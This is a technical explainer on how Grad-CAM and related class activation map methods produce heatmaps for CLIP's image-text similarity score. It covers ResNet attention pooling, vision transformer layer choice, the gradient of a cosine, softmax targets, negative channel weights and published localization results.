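# Grad-CAM, gScoreCAM and Grad-ECLIP: class activation maps for CLIP's image-text similarity

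## CLIP's similarity score and class activation maps

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network, released by OpenAI in 2021, that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Given a photograph and the words "tennis racket", it returns a single number but doesn't show which parts of the photograph led to that score. A class activation map, or CAM, is a heatmap that tries to mark the image regions that led to a network's output. Researchers first developed CAMs for networks that sort images into a fixed list of classes. The main versions for CLIP are Grad-CAM, which uses gradients; ScoreCAM, which scores masked copies of the image; gScoreCAM, a faster method based on ScoreCAM; and Grad-ECLIP, which is designed for CLIP's architecture. All of them add up feature maps from CLIP's image encoder, and they differ mostly in how they weight those maps.

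### The CLIP score

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The model consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that never exchange information until the very end. Each turns its input into a vector, and a linear projection then brings both vectors to the same length, so that one can compare them directly. These projected vectors are the image embedding $F_I$ and the text embedding $F_T$. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between them:

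$$S(I,T) = \cos(F_I, F_T) = \frac{F_I \cdot F_T}{\lVert F_I \rVert \, \lVert F_T \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the vectors do not affect the score.

CLIP is trained on batches of $N$ image-text pairs. Each batch allows $N^2$ combinations, of which only $N$ are real pairs, and the training objective raises the cosine for the real pairs while lowering it for the other $N^2 - N$. Training uses no labels for where objects are, so any ability CLIP has to localize them is a by-product of matching whole images to whole texts.

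A softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Cosines cover too narrow a range to be good inputs for it, so Radford and colleagues multiply every cosine by a scale factor that the model learns during training, capped at 100. The resulting softmax inputs are called logits. The documentation for OpenAI's *CLIP* code describes the released model's logits as cosine similarities times 100.

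The factor turns small differences in cosine similarity into large differences in probability. In the documentation's example, CLIP compares an image of a diagram with three texts, "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and the softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.993, 0.004 and 0.003. These probabilities imply that the cosine for "a diagram" is only about 0.055 higher than the cosine for "a dog".

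CLIP also uses this score to classify images without further training, by embedding each class name as text and picking the one with the highest score. The target score, which the heatmap is meant to explain, can be the plain cosine for one text, which ignores every other text. It can also be a softmax probability, which rises when the other texts fit the image worse. Multiplying the cosine by 100 changes only the overall brightness of a gradient-based map, but putting it through a softmax can change the map's shape.

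The text encoder is a transformer (the architecture behind most language models), and CLIP takes the text embedding from the position of a marker at the end of the text. For a fixed text, $F_T$ is a constant vector, so the CLIP score depends only on the image. The heatmaps here are all on the image side.

### Attention and the two image encoders

Both kinds of CLIP image encoder end by gathering information from many places in the image into one vector, and both do it with an operation known as attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper behind the transformer, defines it in terms of a query, a set of keys and a set of values, all of them vectors. Each position $i$ in the image supplies a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of the query $q$ with each key measures how well they match, and a softmax turns the matches into weights, which then determine how much of each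 value goes into the output:

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \text{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the dot products from growing too large. Suppose three positions have scaled matches of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output consists mostly of the first position's value. With matches of 10, 5 and 0, the first weight would be more than 0.99. A layer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side, each on its own slice of the vectors.

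Radford and colleagues trained five image encoders based on ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, and three based on vision transformers. Most experiments on CLIP heatmaps use only a few of these eight, and two appear often enough to serve as reference points.

| | RN50x16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Type | ResNet | Vision transformer |
| Input image, in pixels | 384 × 384 | 224 × 224 |
| Grid of positions | 12 × 12 | 7 × 7 |
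| Channels | 3,072 | 768 |
| Length of the image embedding | 768 | 512 |
| Final readout | Attention pooling | [CLS] token |

A convolutional network passes the image through a stack of filters, shrinking the grid and adding channels. Each channel is a feature map, a grid of numbers that measure how strongly a learned pattern is present at each position. RN50x16 ends with 3,072 of these maps, each with 144 cells. An ordinary ResNet then averages each map over its cells, but CLIP's ResNets use attention pooling, a single attention layer whose query comes from that average. The keys and values come from the 144 positions and the average. The layer's output, after a linear projection, is the image embedding. Some positions therefore contribute more to the embedding than others, and which ones do depends on the image.

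*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. The model divides an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$. ViT-B/32 uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so a 224 by 224 pixel image has 49 patches. The model linearly maps each patch to a vector of 768 numbers, called a patch token, and adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the image. It also adds a [CLS] token to the sequence, which doesn't correspond to any patch.

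Twelve identical blocks then process the 50 tokens. In each block, an attention layer lets every token collect information from all the others, and a small network then transforms each token separately. Each step adds its result to the token, so the token accumulates contributions as it moves through the network. After the last block, CLIP normalizes the [CLS] token and projects it to form the image embedding, discarding the 49 patch tokens. The patch tokens affect the embedding only through the information [CLS] collected from them in the attention layers, which is a problem for any heatmap built on the last block's output.

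*Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats attention pooling as essentially the same as a transformer's attention layer, because in both the ResNet and the transformer encoder, one query gathers the values of many positions into one vector. The encoders differ more in what a channel means. Each ResNet channel is already a map, while a transformer channel has to be made into one by taking the same coordinate from every patch token and laying the 49 numbers out on a 7 by 7 grid. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this rearrangement is only for visualization and does not imply that the transformer represents space that way internally. Attention mixes the tokens at every block, so the token that started as the top-left patch may end up holding a good deal of information about the rest of the image.

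### The original class activation map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping for convolutional networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, such a network pools each channel over all positions, and a linear layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the pooled values. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $w^c_k$ for the learned weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out the constant that turns a sum into an average, the score for the class is

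$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The second form merely swaps the order of the sums, but it contains the whole method. The inner sum has one value for each position, and that grid of values is the class activation map:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

Suppose a network has two channels, one responding to fur and one to wheels, and the class "dog" has weights of 2 for fur and −1 for wheels. A position with a fur activation of 3 and no wheel activation contributes 6 to the score. A position with a wheel activation of 4 and no fur activation contributes −4. If neither channel activates anywhere else, the score for "dog" is 2, which is exactly the sum of the map's values. Few explanation methods for neural networks can break down a score exactly, and CAM can do so only because everything after the feature maps is linear.

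Zhou and colleagues enlarge the small grid to the size of the image to get a picture. They get a bounding box by keeping the cells whose value exceeds 20 percent of the maximum and drawing a box around the largest connected region. Their best network, trained without bounding boxes, reached a top-5 localization error of 37.1 percent on the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. AlexNet, an earlier network trained with the true boxes, had an error of 34.2 percent.

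The grid's resolution also mattered. On the validation images, an unmodified GoogLeNet with a 7 by 7 grid had a top-5 localization error of 49.3 percent, while a version modified to have a 14 by 14 grid had an error of 43.0 percent, even though it was the worse classifier. The modification changed more than the grid, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution, but Zhou and colleagues attribute the unmodified network's higher error to its coarse grid. ViT-B/32 also has a 7 by 7 grid.

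CAM required modifying the network. Zhou's team replaced the final layers of existing classifiers with a new convolutional layer, followed by pooling and a class layer, and retrained the networks on 1.3 million images. Most of the modified networks lost one or two percentage points of classification accuracy.

Chen, Li and colleagues point out in *gScoreCAM* that CLIP's ResNets lack the average pooling followed by a classification layer that the original CAM needs. The text embedding can't stand in for the class weights, even though CLIP classifies images by comparing their embeddings with it. In RN50x16, the text embedding has 768 coordinates while the feature maps have 3,072 channels, and the attention pooling between them uses weights that depend on the image, so no fixed list of numbers $w_k$ connects the channels to a text. The vision transformers are even further from what CAM needs,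 because their final patch tokens don't enter the score at all. Replacing CLIP's final layers and retraining would produce maps of a different model.

### Grad-CAM

If the network contains no ready-made channel weights, one can estimate them. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, do so with gradients. Let $y$ be the target score. The derivative $\partial y / \partial A^k_{ij}$ indicates how fast the score would change if channel $k$ became slightly more active at position $(i,j)$. Grad-CAM averages these derivatives over all $Z$ positions to get one channel weight:

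$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then forms the weighted sum of the channels and sets negative values to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

$$L_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

The computation takes one forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to keep only the regions that raise the target's score, arguing that negative regions probably belong to other categories. Without the ReLU, their maps sometimes spread beyond the object and localized it less well.

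Grad-CAM yields the same channel weights as CAM, up to a constant factor, for networks with the ending that CAM requires. It also works where CAM does not, since $y$ can be any differentiable output. Selvaraju and colleagues used it for the probability of a caption and for answers to questions about an image. The CLIP score is also differentiable, so Grad-CAM can run on CLIP with no change to the model.

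Grad-CAM generalizes CAM but loses its exact accounting of the score. In a network with average pooling, the derivative of the score with respect to a channel is the same at every position, so averaging it over positions loses no information. With attention pooling, the derivative varies by position because the attention weights do. A channel might raise the score strongly at one position and lower it at others, and its average derivative would then be near zero. The channel weight also estimates only the effect of small changes to the current activations, whereas deleting an object from the image is a large change. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the resulting map is any good.

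Later methods keep the weighted sum of channels but compute the weights differently. ScoreCAM, for instance, replaces gradients with masking: it masks the image with each channel and bases that channel's weight on the masked image's score.

Grad-CAM also requires choosing a layer. On a ResNet, the obvious choice is the last feature maps. A transformer block has several sets of token vectors, and each gives a different map, so "Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" can refer to several procedures. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or closely related methods to vision transformers and found that most don't fully describe how they did it.

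### Localization and faithfulness

One can evaluate a heatmap for localization and for faithfulness. Localization is how well the bright region coincides with the object that the text names. Testing it requires human annotations, such as boxes or outlines, and a rule for comparing the map with them. Selvaraju and colleagues define faithfulness as the ability of a visualization to explain accurately the function that the model has learned. Annotations don't help test this, so the usual method is to alter parts of the image and record how the model's output changes.

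A heatmap can locate an object fairly often and still be a rough guide to what the network's score depends on. Selvaraju's team found that, with the VGG-16 classifier, Grad-CAM and the original CAM localized ImageNet objects about equally well. Grad-CAM had the lower top-1 error (56.5 against 57.2 percent), and CAM had the lower top-5 error (45.1 against 46.4 percent). To test faithfulness, the team covered patches of 2,510 images, measured how the network's score changed, and compared the resulting maps with the heatmaps. The rank correlation was 0.208 for CAM and 0.254 for Grad-CAM, which is still weak.

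A map that localizes an object poorly can still be useful evidence about the model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search in which 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, so they would do badly against a box around the whole person. But they helped the team see what to change in the training set, to which they added male nurses and female doctors. Accuracy on a balanced test set then rose from 82 to 90 percent.

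CLIP is especially prone to this sort of conflict because it responds to written words as well as to objects. Chen and colleagues show a scene with suitcases and a sign that includes the word "baggage". The heatmap from RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image, spreads over both the suitcases and the sign, so it fails when judged against a box around a suitcase. But if the word did raise the CLIP score, a map that leaves the sign dark is less faithful than the RISE map, even if it fits the box better.

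The choice of test therefore affects which method appears better. Chen and colleagues judge gScoreCAM mainly by how well its maps fit boxes around objects and parts of objects. Zhao and colleagues test Grad-ECLIP for both faithfulness, by deleting and inserting pixels, and localization, by comparing its maps with annotated objects.

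## Grad-CAM with an image-text score, on CLIP's ResNet encoders

Grad-CAM requires no change to CLIP, so people tried it almost at once. Zakka (2021) published a Grad-CAM notebook for CLIP in *clip_playground* the year CLIP was released. The maps take a fraction of a second to compute but are often poor, partly because of the signs of the channel weights.

### The computation step by step

On RN50x16, the procedure goes as follows:

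1. Encode the text, which gives the fixed vector $F_T$.
2. Run the image through the convolutional layers and store the output of the last ReLU in layer4, the final group of convolutional blocks. The output consists of 3,072 maps, with no negative values.
3. Continue through the attention pooling to the image embedding $F_I$, and compute the target score.
4. Backpropagate from the score to the stored maps. Only the attention pooling and its output projection lie in between.
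5. Average the 144 derivatives of each channel to get its weight $\alpha_k$.
6. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the results, and set negative values to zero.
7. Enlarge the 12 by 12 grid to the size of the image by interpolation.

Each grid cell corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square, so the smooth outlines in the finished picture come from interpolation. Chen and colleagues use this layer because no other layer with usable channels is closer to CLIP's output. Selvaraju and colleagues preferred late convolutional layers in general because they expected them to offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail.

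Step 4 involves several effects. Raising a single activation $A^k_{ij}$ changes the value and the key at position $(i,j)$, which changes what that position contributes and how much attention it gets. It also shifts the query slightly. The derivative adds up these effects.

### The gradient of a cosine

Backpropagation begins with the derivative of the score with respect to the image embedding. Write $u = F_I/\lVert F_I\rVert$ and $t = F_T/\lVert F_T\rVert$ for the two embeddings scaled to length 1, so that $S = u \cdot t$. Only $F_I$ varies, and the quotient rule gives

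$$\nabla_{F_I} S = \frac{t}{\lVert F_I\rVert} - \frac{(F_I \cdot t)\,F_I}{\lVert F_I\rVert^3} = \frac{t - S\,u}{\lVert F_I\rVert}$$

This gradient is orthogonal to the image embedding, since the dot product of $u$ with the numerator is $u \cdot t - S\,(u \cdot u) = S - S = 0$. This is because changing the length of the image embedding doesn't change the cosine. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama et al., 2025) states the same result and adds that the gradient's length is $\sin\theta/\lVert F_I\rVert$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the embeddings.

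By the chain rule, the derivative for a single activation is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{t - S\,u}{\lVert F_I\rVert} \cdot \frac{\partial F_I}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The last factor is the direction in which the activation moves the image embedding. The derivative is positive if raising the activation turns the embedding toward the text, negative if it turns the embedding away, and zero if it only changes the embedding's length.

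If the image embedding is $(3, 4)$ and the text embedding is $(1, 0)$, the image embedding has length 5, the score is 0.6, and the gradient of the score with respect to the image embedding is $(0.128, -0.096)$. The second coordinate of the gradient is negative, even though the text embedding is zero there, because increasing that coordinate turns the image embedding away from the text embedding. So a channel can get a negative weight because it adds something to the image embedding that the text lacks, even if it doesn't represent anything opposed to the text.

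Some code skips the normalization and starts the backward pass from the text embedding, which is equivalent to differentiating the dot product $F_I \cdot t$. The gradient is then $t$, or $(1, 0)$ in the example. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) explains, for search queries and documents, that a dot-product gradient can change an embedding's length as well as its direction. This gradient usually points in a similar direction to the one with normalization, and at a score of 0.25 they are about 14 degrees apart.

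Even so, the maps can differ a good deal. Suppose that $F_I$ were a linear function of the averaged feature maps, with no constant term, as in the networks that the original CAM was made for. With the dot product as the target, the cells of the map, before the ReLU, would add up to the dot product. With the cosine, they would add up to zero, with negative cells balancing any positive ones, because multiplying every activation by the same positive factor changes the embedding's length but not the cosine. CLIP's attention pooling is not linear, so the balance won't be exact, but there is still reason to expect many negative weights when the target is a cosine.

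### Cosine, logit or softmax probability

Selvaraju et al. use the class score before the softmax. For CLIP, this score can be either the cosine similarity or the logit, which produce maps that differ only in brightness.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter*, introduced the softmax probability as a target for CLIP heatmaps, under the name Softmax-GradCAM. Let $p_c$ be the probability of the target text $c$, and $\alpha^c_k$ the ordinary Grad-CAM weight of channel $k$ with that text's logit as the target. Their channel weight, slightly rearranged, is

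$$\alpha_k^{\text{softmax}} = p_c\,(1-p_c)\left(\alpha^c_k - \sum_{c' \neq c} q_{c'}\,\alpha^{c'}_k\right), \qquad q_{c'} = \frac{p_{c'}}{1-p_c}$$

The $q_{c'}$ are the competing texts' shares of the remaining probability, and they add up to 1. The bracket is therefore the channel's weight for the target minus its average weight for the competitors. If a channel raises every logit equally, the bracket is zero and the channel contributes nothing to the map. This could happen to a channel that responds to something common to all the prompts, such as the photographic look that "a photo of" describes.

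Suppose the two prompts are "boat" and "water", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A channel that responds to hulls has a weight of 0.5 for "boat" and 0.1 for "water", and a channel that responds to waves has weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Ordinary Grad-CAM for "boat" gives both channels nearly the same weight, so it highlights the sea as well as the boat. With the softmax, the hull channel's weight becomes $0.24 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 0.096$ and the wave channel's becomes $0.24 \times (0.4 - 0.6) = -0.048$, so the wave channel now lowers the map's values over the sea.

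In practice, the subtraction often involves only one or two competitors, because CLIP multiplies cosines by 100 before the softmax. A competitor whose cosine is 0.03 higher than another's gets a share about 20 times as large.

The factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ in front of the bracket is largest, at 0.25, when the probability is one half. It falls to about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and goes to zero as the probability approaches 1. All channels share this factor, so it changes a map's brightness but not its shape. A very confident match therefore gives a faint map, and if the computer rounds the probability to 1, the map is zero everywhere. This makes the brightness of unscaled maps a bad guide to how well different texts fit the image.

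Lin and colleagues wanted the maps for segmentation, which means assigning a class to every pixel, using only a list of the objects in each image. They measured the result by mean intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area that they cover together, averaged over classes. On PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset with 20 object classes, ordinary Grad-CAM reached 49.4 percent. A softmax over the 20 class names raised this to 53.3. Adding prompts for common backgrounds, such as water and railways, raised it to 58.6, with gains of 22.8 points for boats and 13.7 for trains. Most of the improvement came from these background prompts, which the researchers chose by hand, knowing what tends to surround the objects.

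These figures are for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, so they don't show how much the softmax helps on a ResNet. Lin's team also tried CLIP's smallest ResNet, RN50. It reached 38.2 percent, and its maps tended to cover only the most distinctive parts of objects.

The softmax has a drawback when an image contains several of the listed objects, because they compete with one another as well as with the background. Lin and colleagues compared 20 prompt templates and found that segmentation was generally better with templates that spread the probability more evenly over the objects present. They chose "a clean origami" followed by the class name. Averaging over many templates improves CLIP's classification of ImageNet photographs, but it was not the best choice for segmentation.

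Better evidence on what the softmax target does in general comes from ordinary classifiers. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated an earlier study of explanations taken after the softmax. They used a VGG-16 network that distinguishes 200 kinds of birds, and picked images for which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. Ordinary Grad-CAM produced much the same map for the two most likely classes. With the softmax, the two maps were almost complementary.

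Eriksson's team then blurred everything except the regions that counted in favor of the second choice. The second choice's share of the probability split between the network's top two species rose from 29 percent to 46 percent with the regions from ordinary Grad-CAM, and to 76 percent with those from the softmax version.

The difference is large, but the test measures probability, which is what the softmax version differentiates. In another of their experiments, changing pixels along the gradient of the logit raised the logit, and changing them along the gradient of the probability raised the probability and the accuracy. Each target seems to explain its own quantity. The cosine is the right target for finding which parts of an image match "boat". The softmax is better suited to explaining why CLIP chose "boat" over "water", but its map can change with the list of alternatives.

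### Early uses

The first published uses of Grad-CAM on CLIP mostly tried to locate things in images without training a detector. In *CLIPCAM*, Hsia, Lin and colleagues (2022) proposed it as a simple baseline for locating objects and actions from text, and reported that it worked on the Open Images and HICO-DET datasets. The *Official implementation of CLIPCAM* runs on four of CLIP's ResNets and two of its vision transformers. It includes a test on grids of four images, and an option that masks the brightest areas of the heatmap and repeats the process so that weaker regions can show up.

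Baldrati, Bertini and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting CLIP-based Multi-modal Approach for Artwork Classification and Retrieval*, used the method as a preliminary check on whether CLIP would work on art. They used descriptions of artworks as the texts and computed the maps from the last convolutional layer. They write that they compute gradients "with respect to textual features", which probably means the dot-product shortcut. The maps highlighted what they considered the most significant parts of each picture, which made them confident that CLIP would do well. They show four examples and no localization score, so it is hard to tell how often the maps look right.

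The most informative early results come from *ReCLIP* (Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues, 2022), which used Grad-CAM as a baseline. *ReCLIP* studied referring expressions, phrases such as "man with backpack" that pick out one object in a scene. A detector proposes boxes, and the system has to choose the right one. The Grad-CAM baseline, run on RN50x16, differentiates the image-text logit with respect to the output of layer4, enlarges the resulting map, sums its values inside each box, and divides the sum by the square root of the box's area. Without the division, large boxes would have an advantage merely because they contain more cells. The formula has no ReLU, so negative values count against a box.

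Their own method isolates each box by cropping the image to it and by blurring everything outside it, then uses CLIP to score the results. The full system adds hand-written rules for phrases like "to the left of". The table leaves those rules out to compare only the two ways of scoring boxes. It gives the percentage of correct choices with RN50x16 and detected boxes.

| Test | Random choice | Grad-CAM | Isolated boxes |
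|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCOg, validation | 18.1 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| RefCOCO+, test A (people) | 13.6 | 52.8 | 46.0 |
| RefCOCO+, test B (other objects) | 19.6 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| RefCOCO, test A (people) | 13.5 | 46.5 | 38.4 |
| RefCOCO, test B (other objects) | 19.2 | 33.7 | 37.2 |

Grad-CAM is far better than chance everywhere, so its maps carry information about where the named object is. It also beats scoring isolated boxes on people, but much of that lead seems to come from box size. Subramanian and colleagues also combined RN50x16 with ViT-B/32 and discarded all boxes smaller than 5 percent of the image. On the people in RefCOCO+, scoring isolated boxes then improved from 50.0 to 60.3 percent, while Grad-CAM improved only from 56.9 to 59.7. Scoring isolated boxes had evidently often chosen tiny boxes by mistake, and Grad-CAM had done so less often.

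Grad-CAM did worse when the right answer was small. On video game scenes, where people are much smaller on average, the same combination of encoders chose correctly 51.5 percent of the time with Grad-CAM and 72.6 percent with isolated boxes, even when the candidates were the true boxes. A 12 by 12 grid, or the 7 by 7 grid of ViT-B/32, is coarse for locating a distant pedestrian.

Choosing among boxes is also easier than drawing one, because the detector has already found the objects and the map only has to be somewhat higher on the right one. When Chen's team drew boxes directly from the Grad-CAM maps, only about 12 percent were correct on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

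### Negative channel weights

Chen and colleagues found one likely reason while trying to explain why Grad-CAM's heatmaps had the lowest total variation of the methods they measured. Total variation is a measure of noise that is high when neighboring cells differ a lot. Grad-CAM's maps averaged 885, against 1,745 for a plain average of all the channels. A low figure can mean that a map has little noise, but it can also mean that the map is nearly empty.

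They found that, across 4,000 random samples, about 47 percent of Grad-CAM's channel weights were negative and the average map was negative at every position. The activations have already been through a ReLU and can't be negative, so the map's negative values come from the weights. Since slightly fewer than half of the weights were negative, those weights must have been larger in magnitude or belonged to more active channels.

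A small example shows how this can wipe out an object. Take a grid of four cells and two channels. The first channel responds only to the object, which is in the first cell, and its activations are $(4, 0, 0, 0)$. The second responds weakly to everything, with activations $(1, 1, 1, 1)$. Their weights are 0.04 and −0.2. The weighted sum is

$$0.04 \times (4,0,0,0) - 0.2 \times (1,1,1,1) = (-0.04,\ -0.2,\ -0.2,\ -0.2)$$

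and the ReLU turns all four cells to zero. The object's cell was the highest of the four, so the weighted sum had located it correctly, but the final map is blank.

The low weight of the object channel may be a result of averaging. Suppose that its derivative is 0.40 in the first cell, the only one where the channel is active, and −0.08 in each of the other three. Grad-CAM averages these derivatives to 0.04, so the negative values from the inactive cells cancel most of the channel's strong support for the text in the first cell. Multiplying derivatives and activations cell by cell, before adding up the channels, would give the first cell a value of $4 \times 0.40 - 0.2 = 1.4$.

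Selvaraju's argument for the ReLU, that negative regions probably belong to other categories, makes sense when part of the map is positive. If the whole map is negative, the sign of a cell no longer separates the object from its surroundings, and only the differences between cells are informative. Not every map is entirely negative. An average over 4,000 samples can be negative everywhere even when many of the individual maps have positive cells, and Grad-CAM does find some objects.

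It is not clear why the weights lean so far negative. The orthogonality of the cosine gradient is a reason to expect many negative weights, but on its own it would make the cells of a map sum to zero, and the average map was below zero everywhere. The cosine also can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happens with ordinary class scores. When Eriksson and colleagues left the ReLU out of Grad-CAM on their bird classifier, the negative areas were much larger than the positive ones in every image they selected for display. The study they were repeating had reported the opposite for such methods, and they suspect the two teams drew their maps differently.

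Another of Chen's measurements suggests that discarding Grad-CAM's negative weights would improve it little. The team computed how well each channel alone overlaps the labeled object, then averaged these overlaps using only Grad-CAM's positive weights. If those weights favored channels that show the object, the average would be well above what equal weights give. It was 0.0390, compared with 0.0380 for equal weights. On this measure, the positively weighted channels are hardly better than a random selection.

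## Grad-CAM on CLIP's vision transformers

On CLIP's ResNets, Grad-CAM is naturally applied to the last feature maps. The vision transformers have no close equivalent. Each of the twelve blocks in ViT-B/32 computes several successive versions of its tokens, and the most obvious choice, the output of the last block, gives a blank map. Getting a heatmap therefore requires choosing which activations to treat as feature maps, which block to take them from, and which tokens' gradients to use.

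### Why the last block gives a blank map

Write $z_0$ for the [CLS] token after the last block and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the patch tokens, with $n = 49$ in ViT-B/32. Only $z_0$ goes into the image embedding, so the CLIP score depends on it alone:

$$S = f(z_0), \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial z_i} = 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

These derivatives are exactly zero for every image and text, so if Grad-CAM averages them over the patches, every channel weight is zero and so is the whole map.

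The patches affect the score only at earlier points in the network. Each block applies layer normalization before the attention layer and again before a small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Layer normalization shifts and rescales each token so that its entries have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Both the normalization and the MLP treat each token separately, and only the attention layer moves information between tokens. In the last block, a patch can therefore influence the score only through the key and value it supplies to [CLS], and later changes to the patch token have no effect on the score.

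Wall and colleagues list six tensors (arrays of numbers) in a transformer block that could serve as Grad-CAM's feature maps. The last column of the table follows from how CLIP forms its image embedding.

| Label | Tensor | Gradient in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Tokens after the first layer normalization | Reaches every patch |
| F2 | Attention weights of each head | Reaches only the weights that [CLS] uses |
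| F3 | Output of each attention head | Zero at the patches |
| F4 | Tokens after the second layer normalization | Zero at the patches |
| F5 | Output of the MLP | Zero at the patches |
| F6 | Output of the block | Zero at the patches |

In earlier blocks, all six can have nonzero gradients at the patches, because later attention layers still carry information from the patches to [CLS].

The final patch tokens are also an odd basis for a heatmap. Cheng (2025) points out that when only the class token ([CLS]) goes on to the output, the other tokens of the last layer are left untrained. The last block applies the same MLP to every token, but training adjusts that MLP only for its effect on [CLS].

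CLIP's ResNets avoid the problem because their last feature maps come just before the attention layer that forms the image embedding, while the output of the last transformer block comes just after it. In attention pooling, every position supplies a key and a value, so every position receives a gradient. How much it receives depends on its attention weight. For a single head, let $a_i$ be the weight of position $i$, $v_i$ its value and $o$ the pooled output. A small change in the value, or a small change $\delta m_i$ in how well the key matches the query, changes the output by

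$$\delta o = a_i\,\delta v_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta o = a_i\,(v_i - o)\,\delta m_i$$

Both effects are proportional to $a_i$, so a position with little attention has little influence through either. In the ResNets, changing a position also shifts the query slightly, so even a position with little attention gets some gradient.

Some newer vision transformers end the same way. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) write in *LeGrad* that SigLIP, a later model similar to CLIP, replaces the [CLS] readout with attention pooling over the final patch tokens, using a learned query. The last block's output therefore has usable gradients in such a model, unlike in CLIP's own vision transformers.

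### Stepping back before the last attention layer

The usual remedy is to take the tokens from before the last attention layer. Chen et al. and Zhao et al. use the output of the penultimate block. Lin et al. use the tokens after the first layer normalization of the last block (F1 in the table). *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, from the documentation of the image classification toolbox MMClassification, suggests the same place for vision transformers in general.

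The two places are separated only by layer normalization, which removes a token's length. If every entry of a patch token doubles, the normalized token stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that the software adds to avoid dividing by zero. In the last block, a patch affects the score only through its normalized token, so the original token's length has no effect on the score. The gradient $g_i$ at the penultimate block's output is therefore orthogonal to the patch token $x_i$, just as the gradient of a cosine is orthogonal to the image embedding.

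This has a strange consequence for Grad-CAM. Before the ReLU, the map's value at patch $i$ is the average gradient multiplied by the token:

$$\sum_k \alpha_k x_{ik} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j \cdot x_i, \qquad \text{where } g_i \cdot x_i = 0$$

A patch's value on the map comes entirely from the gradients of other patches. The map may still highlight an object if those gradients happen to align with the object's tokens, but a patch's value is hard to interpret as that patch's own effect on the score. After the layer normalization, a patch's gradient is no longer orthogonal to its token, so it does contribute to the patch's value.

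Zhao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM on the penultimate block's output often highlights points unrelated to the text. They suggest that vision transformers' layer features are unsuitable for CAM methods. That may be true, but the algebra gives another possible reason, which is specific to the tensor they used.

Both choices have the further problem that transformer tokens have no natural zero. A ResNet's feature maps come out of a ReLU, so a zero means that the channel's feature was not detected at that position. Token entries can be positive or negative, and the offsets in layer normalization shift them by the same amount in every patch. Suppose that two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.3 and offsets of 0.2 and 1. The offsets then add $0.5 \times 0.2 - 0.3 \times 1 = -0.2$ to every cell of the map. A cell that would otherwise be 0.15 falls to −0.05, and Grad-CAM's ReLU sets it to zero,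 even though the shift has nothing to do with that patch's content. The differences between cells are therefore more informative than their signs.

Bousselham and colleagues tried Grad-CAM on different layers of OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and kept the layer that performed best. For ViT-B/16, which has twelve blocks, that was layer 8, according to the supplement to the conference version of their paper, *LeGrad* (2025). They tested the maps on OpenImagesV7, a dataset in which people have marked individual points as inside or outside an object. For each class in an image, they kept the parts of the map above half its maximum value and computed the mean intersection over union on the marked points.

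| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, best layer | 8.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| LeGrad | 48.4 | 47.7 | 46.5 |

Picking the layer by its results favors Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM still did badly, especially on the two larger models. LeGrad, which the team designed for transformers, combines gradients of the attention weights from every layer and did about equally well on all three models. The larger models evidently contain information about where objects are that Grad-CAM fails to show. The fixed brightness threshold may exaggerate the gap, since it would remove most of the object from a map with a few very bright spots.

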